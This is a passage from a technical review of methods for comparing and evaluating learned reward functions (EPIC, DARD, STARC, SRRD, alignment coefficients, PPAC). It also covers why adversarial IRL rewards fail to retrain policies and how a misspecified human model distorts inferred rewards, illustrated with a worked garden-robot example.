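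Shaping still cancels, but only because the last term reuses $S''$ instead of a state that really follows $S'$, so some impossible moves remain. For the robot's step from the gate to the first stretch of path, $S'$ may be the flowerbed and $S''$ the second stretch, so the formula uses the reward for jumping from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such jumps are much closer to real moves than the ones EPIC uses.

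They tested both distances in Bouncing Balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The table gives distances from the true reward, measured on random behaviour, and the average true return of policies trained on each reward.

| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
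| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, including impossible transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rows show the effect of impossible transitions most clearly. In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the ordinary regression reward and the true reward was 0.690, although policies trained on the regression reward did well. When the team included impossible transitions in the training data, the distance fell to 0.014, but the policies did no better. The team had chosen inputs for the Bouncing Balls networks that would make errors on impossible transitions likely. In Reacher, where the inputs were ordinary, the effect was smaller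 but still large enough to matter.

There, the preference-based reward had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than the regression reward did (0.182). But policies trained on the preference-based reward earned 32.8, while those trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. EPIC also ranked the two rewards wrongly when the team measured it on an expert's transitions. DARD ranked them correctly on both kinds of behaviour.

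However, DARD was a poor guide to how well the preference-based reward would do. In Reacher, the preference-based reward's distance was only 0.014 greater than the regression reward's, yet the return fell by 60%. In Bouncing Balls, the preference-based reward had a larger DARD distance, 0.110, but policies trained on it still beat those trained on the true reward. DARD can therefore help in choosing between rewards for the same task, but a distance that is safe in one task may not be safe in another.

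DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. A learned model of the dynamics usually worked about as well as the simulator. But on the Reacher expert's transitions, the model's small errors lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, which made the reward look better than it was. DARD mostly compares noise when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in PointMaze with its short time steps. Wulfe and colleagues advise against using it in such tasks. They also didn't prove a regret bound.

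### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues had a different objection to EPIC. Its guarantee compares regret with the size of the rewards, but the share of the available return that a policy loses is what matters. The rewards can be enormous even when the best and worst policies have similar returns, so regret that is small relative to the rewards can still be a large share of the available return.

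In the slippery path example, the robot stays on the path 80% of the time, so adding 200 to the reward for staying on it and subtracting 800 from the reward for sliding off changes no policy's expected return. If we make these changes to both the true reward and its exact negative, the changes are large enough to dominate both results. The canonical forms of the two new rewards are then strongly correlated, so their EPIC distance is small, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. EPIC's guarantee still holds because the norm is now huge, but this also makes the bound too loose to be useful.

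STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. A distance in this family needs a canonical form, a norm to remove the scale, and a way of measuring how far apart the results are. The simplest canonical form takes any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and uses its value function $V^\pi$, the expected return from each state:

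$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Averaging over the real next states $S'$ removes S'-redistribution, and using the values as a potential removes shaping. In the dry garden, a robot that chooses its route at random has a value of 6.05 at the gate, halfway between 4 for crossing and 8.1 for taking the path. The flowerbed has a value of 10 and the first stretch of path a value of 9, which discounting reduces to 9 and 8.1. The canonical reward is therefore −5 + 9 − 6.05 = −2.05 for crossing and 0 + 8.1 − 6.05 = 2.05 for taking the path. It is 0 for every move after the gate. The canonical reward keeps only the difference of 4.1 between the two routes, which is all that affects the robot's choice.

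Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also proved two properties that they call soundness and completeness. Write $\hat J$ for a policy's expected return under the learned reward, as opposed to its true expected return $J$. Soundness means that there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

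$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R).$$

If the distance is small, switching to a policy with a higher return under the learned reward cannot lose much of the available true return. This result covers partly trained policies, whereas the theorem about EPIC covers only optimal ones.

Completeness is the lower bound. There is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies satisfies $\hat J(\pi_2) \ge \hat J(\pi_1)$ and

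$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R).$$

If the distance is large, some change of policy increases the learned reward but significantly reduces the true one. The example of the agent that moves at random doesn't contradict this. STARC takes the dynamics into account, so all the rewards in that example reduce to zero, and the distance between them is zero.

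Even so, a large STARC distance doesn't mean the fully optimised policy will have regret. Under the garden reward with a penalty of −20 for the flowerbed, switching from crossing to waiting looks like an improvement, but it loses 4 out of a possible 8.1. The distance has to reflect that error, even though going round is still the best policy.

Any other measure that is both sound and complete differs from STARC by at most constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that a substantially better measure is unlikely. But constant factors can matter a lot in practice, and the theorems don't guarantee that $U$ and $L$ are close.

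To compare the measures, the team generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew 49,152 pairs of random reward functions and calculated how well 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC when all three used the same kind of norm. STARC had an advantage in this test because it used the dynamics of the environment in which the team measured regret, whereas EPIC does not use them.

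The choice of norm sometimes mattered more than the canonical form. Using absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's canonical form with norms that depend only on the largest values lowered its correlation to 0.052. Still, STARC's canonical form did better than EPIC's for 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance.

These environments were small enough for exact calculation. In Reacher, which has continuous states and actions, the team had to estimate STARC from samples, and the results were much less accurate. On a scale where identical rewards are 0 apart and opposite rewards are 2 apart, the estimates were:

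| Compared with the true reward | Real distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0 | 0.90 |
| Extra, less important target | not known | 1.26 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 expected | 1.38 |
| Opposite reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first alone would suggest that two equivalent rewards are quite different. Noise in the samples makes equivalent rewards look less similar and opposite rewards look less opposed. Skalse and colleagues say this isn't a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank rewards.

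Ranking rewards by distance can fail too. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues estimated STARC distances in HalfCheetah, a running task. The shaped version of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.67, while a reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal had one of 0.25.

STARC also requires samples from the environment where the policy will run. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, since anyone who wants to know how a reward will perform in a new environment can use that environment's dynamics. But this is impossible if nobody knows those dynamics yet. For example, the two rewards on the slippery grid have a STARC distance of zero while the grid is slippery, even though they become opposites when it dries. EPIC would show a difference between them before the grid dries, because it doesn't remove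 S'-redistribution.

### Distances for incomplete records

Nyanhongo and colleagues showed how missing transitions distort EPIC's averages and designed a distance for incomplete data. They also objected to the amount of computation STARC needs, because estimating a value function can take as much as training a policy, a step these distances are supposed to avoid.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts from EPIC's three averages, but takes each one over states that follow one another in the data. The averages then no longer remove all the shaping, so four more terms cancel what is left. Two of those terms can still involve transitions missing from the data, but they are chosen so that the data is likely to contain at least some of the transitions they need. SRRD needs more computation than EPIC and about as much as DARD.

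Nyanhongo and colleagues proved that regret also shrinks to zero as the SRRD distance does. Another of their theorems, about missing data, assumes that almost none of the transitions that follow the normal course of events are missing. They tested SRRD in settings ranging from small grids to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one experiment, they used IRL to infer rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified each agent by finding the rewards most similar to its own. SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at matching rewards that came from the same agent. This helps sort agents by their goals, but it doesn't show that the inferred rewards are close to the true ones, since IRL could make the same mistake every time.

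### Checking a reward against a person's judgements

Outside experiments, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Muslimani and colleagues therefore proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of runs with a person's. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts those tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

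The coefficient measures how many pairs are in the wrong order, not how much regret the errors cause. Suppose the gardener prefers going round to crossing, and crossing to waiting. A reward with a penalty of −20 for the flowerbed reverses crossing and waiting, so $P = 2$, $Q = 1$ and the coefficient is 1/3. A reward with no penalty for the flowerbed reverses going round and crossing, and its coefficient is also 1/3. But the first reward causes no regret, while the second causes a regret of 4.1.

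Shaping can change the coefficient only if the runs, or groups of runs, have different distributions of starting states. In the original study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small simulated task. Seeing the coefficient increased their rate of choosing a reward that produced good policies by 41%.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven participants had to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, to match an expert's preferences between video clips. All of them could see each clip's return under their reward, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant,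 but because the groups were small, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into a loss function for training reward networks. In three simulated tasks, networks trained with it did at least as well as those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Anyone who trains a network this way needs a separate set of comparisons for evaluation, because a high score on the training comparisons would show only that the network had learned to fit them.

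The coefficient can also replace policy training when the true reward is known. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used it to evaluate rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. Their method learns from preferences between imagined runs. Training policies would have taken a lot of computation, and finding optimal ones was infeasible because a single run of the insulin simulator lasts 5,760 steps, so they compared rankings of 500 runs instead. When both methods started from the same realistic description of one insulin goal, the learned reward scored 0.85 and a reward written directly by a language model scored 0.27. For one pandemic goal, both scored below zero, a failure found without any training on the learned rewards.

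These 500 runs came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. They may not include the places that a policy trained on the learned reward would go, so a reward with an error like Mirage's could still get a high score.

A narrow set of comparisons can miss even ordinary errors. Wang and colleagues tested only whether a reward scored runs by a well-trained agent higher than runs by a half-trained one. The alignment coefficient was 1 both for the true reward and for one with a large bonus for an unrelated goal.

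They proposed a more sensitive measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal policy. An algorithm first imitates the rejected runs, then changes the resulting policy in steps until it behaves like the one that produced the preferred runs. In theory, each step is an improvement under the true reward, so the correct order of the policies is known even though the true reward is not. PPAC compares this order with the candidate reward's ranking of the same policies. In HalfCheetah, the true reward and its shaped version both scored 0.99, a reward with a small unrelated bonus scored 0.75, and one with a large bonus scored 0.52.

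PPAC avoids training a policy on the candidate reward, but it needs an accurate estimate of how good each action is for the optimal policy, which is hard to get from a few runs. Its intermediate policies also lie between the rejected and preferred behaviours. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence of a good reward only in situations the supplied runs cover.

The choice between these measures depends on what someone wants to know and what information they have:

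| Question | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How well does a policy trained on this reward perform here? | Policy training | The environment and a true score |
| Do two rewards differ in ways that could matter under new dynamics? | EPIC | Both rewards, on any transition |
| Do they differ on roughly the moves that are possible here? | DARD | Both rewards and a model of the dynamics |
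| How costly could it be here to optimise one reward instead of the other? | STARC | Both rewards, samples of the dynamics and a value function |
| Do two incomplete records of rewards reflect similar goals? | SRRD | Rewards for the recorded transitions |
| Does a reward rank these runs as a person does? | Trajectory alignment coefficient | The person's comparisons |
| Does the return rise as behaviour approaches the preferred runs? | PPAC | Preferred and rejected runs, and the ability to run policies |

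## Why do rewards learned from demonstrations fail when a new policy is trained on them?

In PointMaze, adversarial IRL produced good policies, but its rewards could not be used to train new ones. We can see how this can happen by looking at what the algorithm computes, and then at what its reward would contain if every step worked perfectly.

### The generator and the discriminator

Older IRL algorithms find the best behaviour for the current reward before each adjustment to it. In a large task, this takes a full run of reinforcement learning every time. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) avoids these repeated runs by alternating small updates to the policy and the reward. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

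Here the imitator, called the generator, is a policy $\pi$. The other part, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward term $g$ and the shaping term $h$ are functions that the algorithm learns. In the state-only version, $g$ depends on $s$ alone. The generator's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ is already known, so the program just inserts it. Training repeats four steps:

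1. Run the generator and record its transitions.
2. Adjust $g$ and $h$ so that $D$ is higher on the expert's transitions and lower on the generator's.
3. Give the generator a reward of $\log D - \log(1-D)$ for each transition, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second part is the bonus for randomising in the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) model.
4. Improve the generator slightly on this reward, using any reinforcement learning algorithm.

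Suppose the generator starts by crossing the flowerbed half the time, while the gardener crosses 11.4% of the time. At the gate, the best possible discriminator gives crossing a $D$ of 0.114/(0.114 + 0.5) = 0.19. The generator's reward is then −1.48 for crossing and 0.57 for taking the path, so it learns to cross less. Once it crosses as often as the gardener, $D$ is 1/2 for both choices and both rewards are zero.

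But $f$ is not zero, because $D$ equals 1/2 only if $\exp f$ equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), has no $\pi$ in its discriminator. Fu and colleagues point out that GAIL's perfect discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it is useless as a reward.

### What would a perfect fit recover?

When the generator matches the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and the discriminator is optimal,

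$$f(s,a,s') = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) = A^{\text{soft}}(s,a).$$

The second equality comes from the MCE model with $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the reward. In this model, the logarithm of an action's probability is its soft advantage, which is its soft $Q$-value minus the softened maximum over all actions. In the garden, $f$ is −2.17 for crossing, −0.12 for taking the path and 0 for every later move, because only one action is available after the gate.

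An advantage depends on both what the gardener wants and how the garden is laid out. Suppose turning left at the gate leads to the flowerbed, turning right leads to the path, and the learned reward for each turn is its advantage. If the garden is then mirrored, a robot that optimises this reward will still turn right, into the flowerbed, with a regret of 4.1. Fu and colleagues use a similar three-state example to prove that, if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

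The shaping term $h$ is there to absorb the part that depends on the dynamics, leaving the reward in $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that this works if the environment is deterministic, both $g$ and the true reward $r$ depend only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. They call two states linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and they count chains of links. Every state must be linked to every other. To see why, write out the perfect fit, with $V$ for the soft value of a state:

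$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\big[g(s) - h(s)\big] - \big[r(s) - V(s)\big] = \gamma\big[V(s') - h(s')\big].$$

The left side does not depend on the next state, so $V - h$ must be the same for every state that can follow $s$. Because all states are linked, $V - h$ is the same for every state. So $h$ equals $V$ plus a constant, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

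The garden fails the connectivity condition because the robot has a choice only at the gate. A state-only reward of −4.1 for the flowerbed and 0 for the dock would fit the demonstrations as well as −5 for the flowerbed and 10 for the dock. If the robot could also wait in any state, the links would join all five states and the condition would hold.

In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, apart from a constant. The state-action version recovered an advantage, and when the dynamics changed, a policy trained on it did little better than acting at random. In the maze with the moving wall, which Fu and colleagues introduced and Gleave and colleagues later used, policies trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. In a harder test, a four-legged robot had to run with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. A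 policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied by GAIL.

### Why ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation

A reward that mixes in the dynamics can fail when the wall moves, but it should still work in the maze where the algorithm learned it. If $f$ were equal to $\log \pi_E$ everywhere, a new policy $\pi$ trained on it with the bonus for randomising would have an expected return of

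$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\log \pi_E(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is never above zero and reaches zero only when the new policy acts like the expert in every state it visits, so retraining would reproduce the expert. Without the bonus, the new policy would still find the best route if the expert followed the MCE model and the maze were deterministic, because $f$ would differ from the true reward only by scale and shaping.

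Ambiguity could explain why the state-action reward in the first version of Gleave and colleagues' experiment worked in the training maze and failed in the other one. But in the final version, policies trained on either IRL reward failed in the training maze too, so ambiguity can't be the only cause.

The EPIC distances support this conclusion better for the state-only reward than for the state-action reward. When an action determines the next state, a state-action reward can contain shaping written as a function of the action. EPIC does not treat this as shaping, so some of the state-action reward's distance may be harmless in the training maze. The state-only reward cannot contain such shaping if the maze meets Fu and colleagues' conditions, but its distance was still 0.572.

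The new policies may have failed because reinforcement learning did not optimise the learned rewards, even if the rewards were sound. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the confidence interval for the nine policies trained on the state-only reward is less than 0.1 wide, so they must all have ended with nearly the same return. The same training algorithm also did well on the true reward. However, a learned reward could be highest for the right behaviour and still cause every new policy to get stuck in the same poor behaviour during training. Gleave and colleagues report only the true returns, but scoring the generator and the new policies under the frozen learned reward would help to settle this. If the new policies scored higher than the generator, the reward would be favouring the wrong behaviour, and if they scored lower, the training would have failed.

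### Penalties that disappear

A perfect fit everywhere requires data from everywhere. For a given generator, the formula for $D$ implies that the best $f$ is

$$f(s,a,s') = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)},$$

where $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are how often the expert and the generator visit state $s$. The last term penalises places that the generator visits more often than the expert does. Where neither goes, the formula has no value, and the learned reward depends on how the neural network happens to generalise.

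If an early generator in PointMaze wanders into a far corner that the demonstrations never visit, the discriminator learns to give the corner a low reward, and the generator learns to stay away. Later batches contain no visits to the corner. As the discriminator trains on these batches, the reward for the corner can rise without reducing the discriminator's accuracy on them. A new policy begins by moving at random, so it may reach the corner and no longer be penalized there.

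In an appendix to their original paper, Fu and colleagues wrote that the reward can "forget" the signal it gave an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce the effect, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They did not report how much this helped. Gleave and colleagues do not list this use of earlier samples among their settings.

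Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable only on the transitions the generator makes, which is consistent with this mechanism. Their distances on the expert's transitions, 0.52 and 0.93, don't obviously support that suggestion, since a reward that was right near the expert's route should be close to the true one there. But the distances don't refute it either, because EPIC's averages include impossible transitions even when all the states come from the expert's runs, and errors on those transitions could have increased the distances. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* gives more direct evidence that neural networks can assign spuriously high rewards where data are scarce, though for rewards learned from preferences.

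### A reward fitted to one moving policy

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, trace the problem to the shortcut that made adversarial methods computationally practical. Older algorithms run a full round of policy training on each new reward, so the final reward has already passed something like a retraining test. An adversarial algorithm only uses its reward to improve a policy that is already partly trained, so it never tests whether the same reward could train a new policy from scratch.

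In tests on simulated robots, an algorithm built on GAIL learned a state-only reward from 100 expert runs. When new policies were trained on the final reward in the same environment, the four-legged Ant earned a negative true return. Hopper, Walker and Humanoid stopped improving before they reached expert performance.

The team then changed the algorithm in several ways. They kept all past generator runs as training data for the discriminator. They trained five generators and averaged five discriminators. They also occasionally replaced a generator with an untrained one, less often as training went on. The table shows how well the learned reward correlated with the true one on states the learner visited:

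| Version of the algorithm | One generator | Five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard, with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard, with past runs kept | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard, with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All changes except past runs | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All changes except restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The standard errors are as high as 0.16 with one generator but no more than 0.05 with five. Keeping past runs helps, which is what we would expect if penalties disappear. Restarts help more, and removing them does the most damage, which suggests that fitting the reward to a single policy's progress is a bigger problem than disappearing penalties. A larger network makes the reward worse, so the failures probably weren't caused by too small a network.

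The best evidence about causes comes from changing one part of the algorithm at a time, but applying that evidence to PointMaze takes some inference. GAIL's rewards have an additional reason to fail, because GAIL lacks the term that preserves a reward in adversarial IRL. The correlations don't account for reward shaping, so they may understate how useful some of the rewards were.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure with adversarial IRL itself. A simulated robot arm had to complete a task, such as reaching past a wall, while moving at a set speed. The researchers supplied the reward for the task, so the algorithm only had to learn the reward for speed, from 60,000 expert runs. The generator learned to move at the right speed. A new agent trained on the learned reward completed the task every time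 but did not move at the right speed, even with the same task and target position. So the failure can also occur outside PointMaze and with another team's code, even when the true reward is very simple.

### How much does unstable training matter?

The reward lags behind the generator if the discriminator learns too slowly, and the generator has to keep adjusting to a different reward if the discriminator changes too abruptly. Gleave and colleagues found that the adversarial rewards improved more slowly and less steadily than those learned by regression or from preferences. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies an adversarial method to language models, warns that one discriminator update per policy update leaves the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its method uses several discriminator updates per policy update,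 stores old examples and limits the size of the reward.

Instability could explain why some runs produce better rewards than others, but it does not by itself explain why the generator did well while its reward failed. No experiment in PointMaze isolates the effect of instability.

Details of the set-up may matter as much. Fu and colleagues, who used a linear function for the reward term, got a state-only reward to work in the altered maze. Gleave and colleagues, who used a neural network with two hidden layers, did not. A linear function cannot change its value in one corner of the maze without changing it elsewhere, so it has much less freedom to go wrong where there are no data. This may explain the different results, but the teams also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Fu and colleagues searched for good settings while Gleave and colleagues mostly kept the defaults.

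### Do later methods narrow the gap?

Later work shows that new policies can be trained on rewards learned from demonstrations. However, these studies mostly compare IRL with other ways of learning from an expert, so they don't measure how much of the gap with preference-based learning remains.

Sapora and colleagues got much better results from retraining with all their changes in place, but new policies still learned slowly in Walker and Ant. They therefore added a shaping term to the learned reward, using an evolutionary search to find the one that made new policies learn fastest. New policies then matched or beat the expert in Hopper and Humanoid. The rewards also transferred to robots with different limb lengths, where the new policies did better than copies of the expert's policy. The search trains many policies from scratch, so it makes sense only with a simulator that takes little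 compute to run.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that another method, by Ni and colleagues, produced new policies that matched the expert. This method adjusts the reward to directly reduce a measure of the difference between the expert's behaviour and the policy's. A further method uses no generator and estimates the expert's distribution of behaviour from the demonstrations alone, so the reward can't become fitted to a changing policy.

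Glazer and colleagues shared one reward across several tasks, each with its own generator, so that the reward wouldn't depend on the details of any single task. When they learned the speed reward from only one kind of task, such as closing a drawer, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on that kind of task but only 20–50% on four other kinds. They conclude that a reward needs a wide variety of training tasks to transfer to new ones.

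*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) replaces adversarial training with updates that, in theory, never make the expert's behaviour less probable under the model. Its method matched or beat leading methods at recovering rewards and imitating experts in simulated robotics. The updates address the instability of adversarial training, but a reward that makes the expert's behaviour probable can still be wrong in situations the expert never encounters.

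In 2026, Villin and colleagues proposed a method for learning rewards that transfer, in which the algorithm chooses where the expert gives demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They proved that the worst loss across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/$n$ after $n$ rounds, and that this rate does not depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which has much less freedom than a neural network to be wrong away from the data.

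When a reward is learned in one environment and then frozen for use in another, any error in fitting it carries over into the new environment's calculations in proportion to its size. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels this leading effect, though other errors from limited data remain. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The method needs data from the new environment in advance. Because different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, the user also has to fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. If that choice is wrong, more accurate estimation will not correct it.

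## What if the assumed model of the human is wrong?

IRL and preference-based learning both use a behavioural model $f$ to work backwards from what a person did to what the person wants. If the person really follows another rule, $g$, the algorithm looks for a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R_\star),$$

where $R_\star$ is the true reward. Whatever separates the two rules has to go somewhere, and it goes into the reward. More data only make the algorithm surer of the wrong answer.

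The assumed model normally differs somewhat from how people behave. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are more impatient over short delays than long ones, and that they are often sensitive to risk. Standard IRL assumes a constant discount factor and risk neutrality.

### An impatient gardener

Suppose the penalty for crossing the flowerbed is only 2, and the gardener, on reflection, would use a discount factor of 0.9. Going round is then worth 8.1 and crossing is worth −2 + 9 = 7. At the controls, however, the gardener is impatient and acts as if the discount factor were 0.5, so going round seems to be worth 2.5 and crossing 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gardener crosses in 56% of runs.

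The algorithm is given the dock's value of 10, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It correctly infers from the 56% that crossing seemed better to the gardener by 0.5. It then solves −$p$ + 9 − 8.1 = 0.5 for the flowerbed penalty $p$ and gets 0.4. A robot that optimises this reward crosses the flowerbed, with a regret of 1.1.

The same impatience can be harmless. If the true penalty for crossing the flowerbed were 5, as before, the gardener would cross in 22% of runs and the algorithm would infer a penalty of 3.4. That estimate is too low, but the robot would still go round the flowerbed.

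### Which errors can IRL tolerate?

In 2022 Skalse and Abate worked out when a wrong model still yields a reward with the right optimal policies, or with the right ranking of all policies:

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
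| Maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomising |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates misspecification best, but it still fails when the demonstrator is a maximum causal entropy (MCE) one. If the flowerbed had ten equally good exits, an MCE gardener would cross it slightly more than half the time, because the extra choice is worth more to the gardener than the 4.1 lost by crossing. An algorithm that assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly infer that crossing was better.

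These are yes-or-no results, and a reward that is slightly wrong may be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore asked how far the learned reward can be from the true one. They used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1, on which most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. For the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models, they proved that the error stays within $\epsilon$ exactly when the real rule has the form

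$$g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ never moves a reward function by more than $\epsilon$. In other words, the real demonstrator must act just as the assumed one would with a slightly different reward. This answers the question in principle, but it is hard to check for any actual person, so Skalse and Abate also looked at particular kinds of error.

A small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose the gardener hardly cares about any of this, so all the true rewards are a thousandth of their usual size. The gardener then crosses in 49.95% of runs. If every reward had the opposite sign, the figure would be 50.05%, a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward function large while the preference it expresses stays weak. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any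 model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, no limit on the change in behaviour guarantees a distance below 1.

But the example works only if the gardener is nearly indifferent. If the gardener crosses in 11.4% of runs, the same error changes the inferred advantage of crossing only from −4.1 to −4.08.

A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would, but their 2024 theorem shows that the distance between the learned and true rewards can reach 0.5 or more, however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. The error arises because reward shaping cancels only under the discount factor used to compute it.

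Suppose the garden has its usual penalty of 5, the gardener uses a discount factor of 0.9, and the algorithm assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits the gardener's runs perfectly gives −895.08 for entering the flowerbed, 1,010 for going from there to the dock, and 10 for reaching the dock by the path. With a discount factor of 0.89, crossing the flowerbed is worth 3.82 and going round is worth 7.92, and the difference of 4.1 is correct. But a robot that plans with the correct factor of 0.9 values crossing at 13.92 and going round at 8.1, so it crosses.

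A wrong model of the dynamics is just as dangerous in theory. S'-redistribution causes the error, as it does when a robot moves to a new environment, and again even a small mistake in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward.

All of this describes the worst case. An algorithm that favoured small rewards would explain the gardener's runs with a penalty of 5.08 for the flowerbed, and its robot would go round it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but we need experiments to learn how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues ran such experiments in 2021 and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that the errors shrink as the models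 improve.

### Can an algorithm learn the model too?

If nobody knows the right model, an algorithm could try to infer both the model and the reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer is assumed to know the person's complete policy and has to split it into these two parts.

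Any reward function can explain the observed policy, because some planner turns that function into that policy. Suppose a gardener always drives the robot round the flowerbed. The gardener might want to protect the flowers and plan well. The gardener might also want nothing and go round out of habit, or find each habitual action rewarding in itself. Or the gardener might want to crush the flowers but plan so badly that every attempt ends on the path. All four explanations predict the same actions in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy a robot then follows, its regret under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible.

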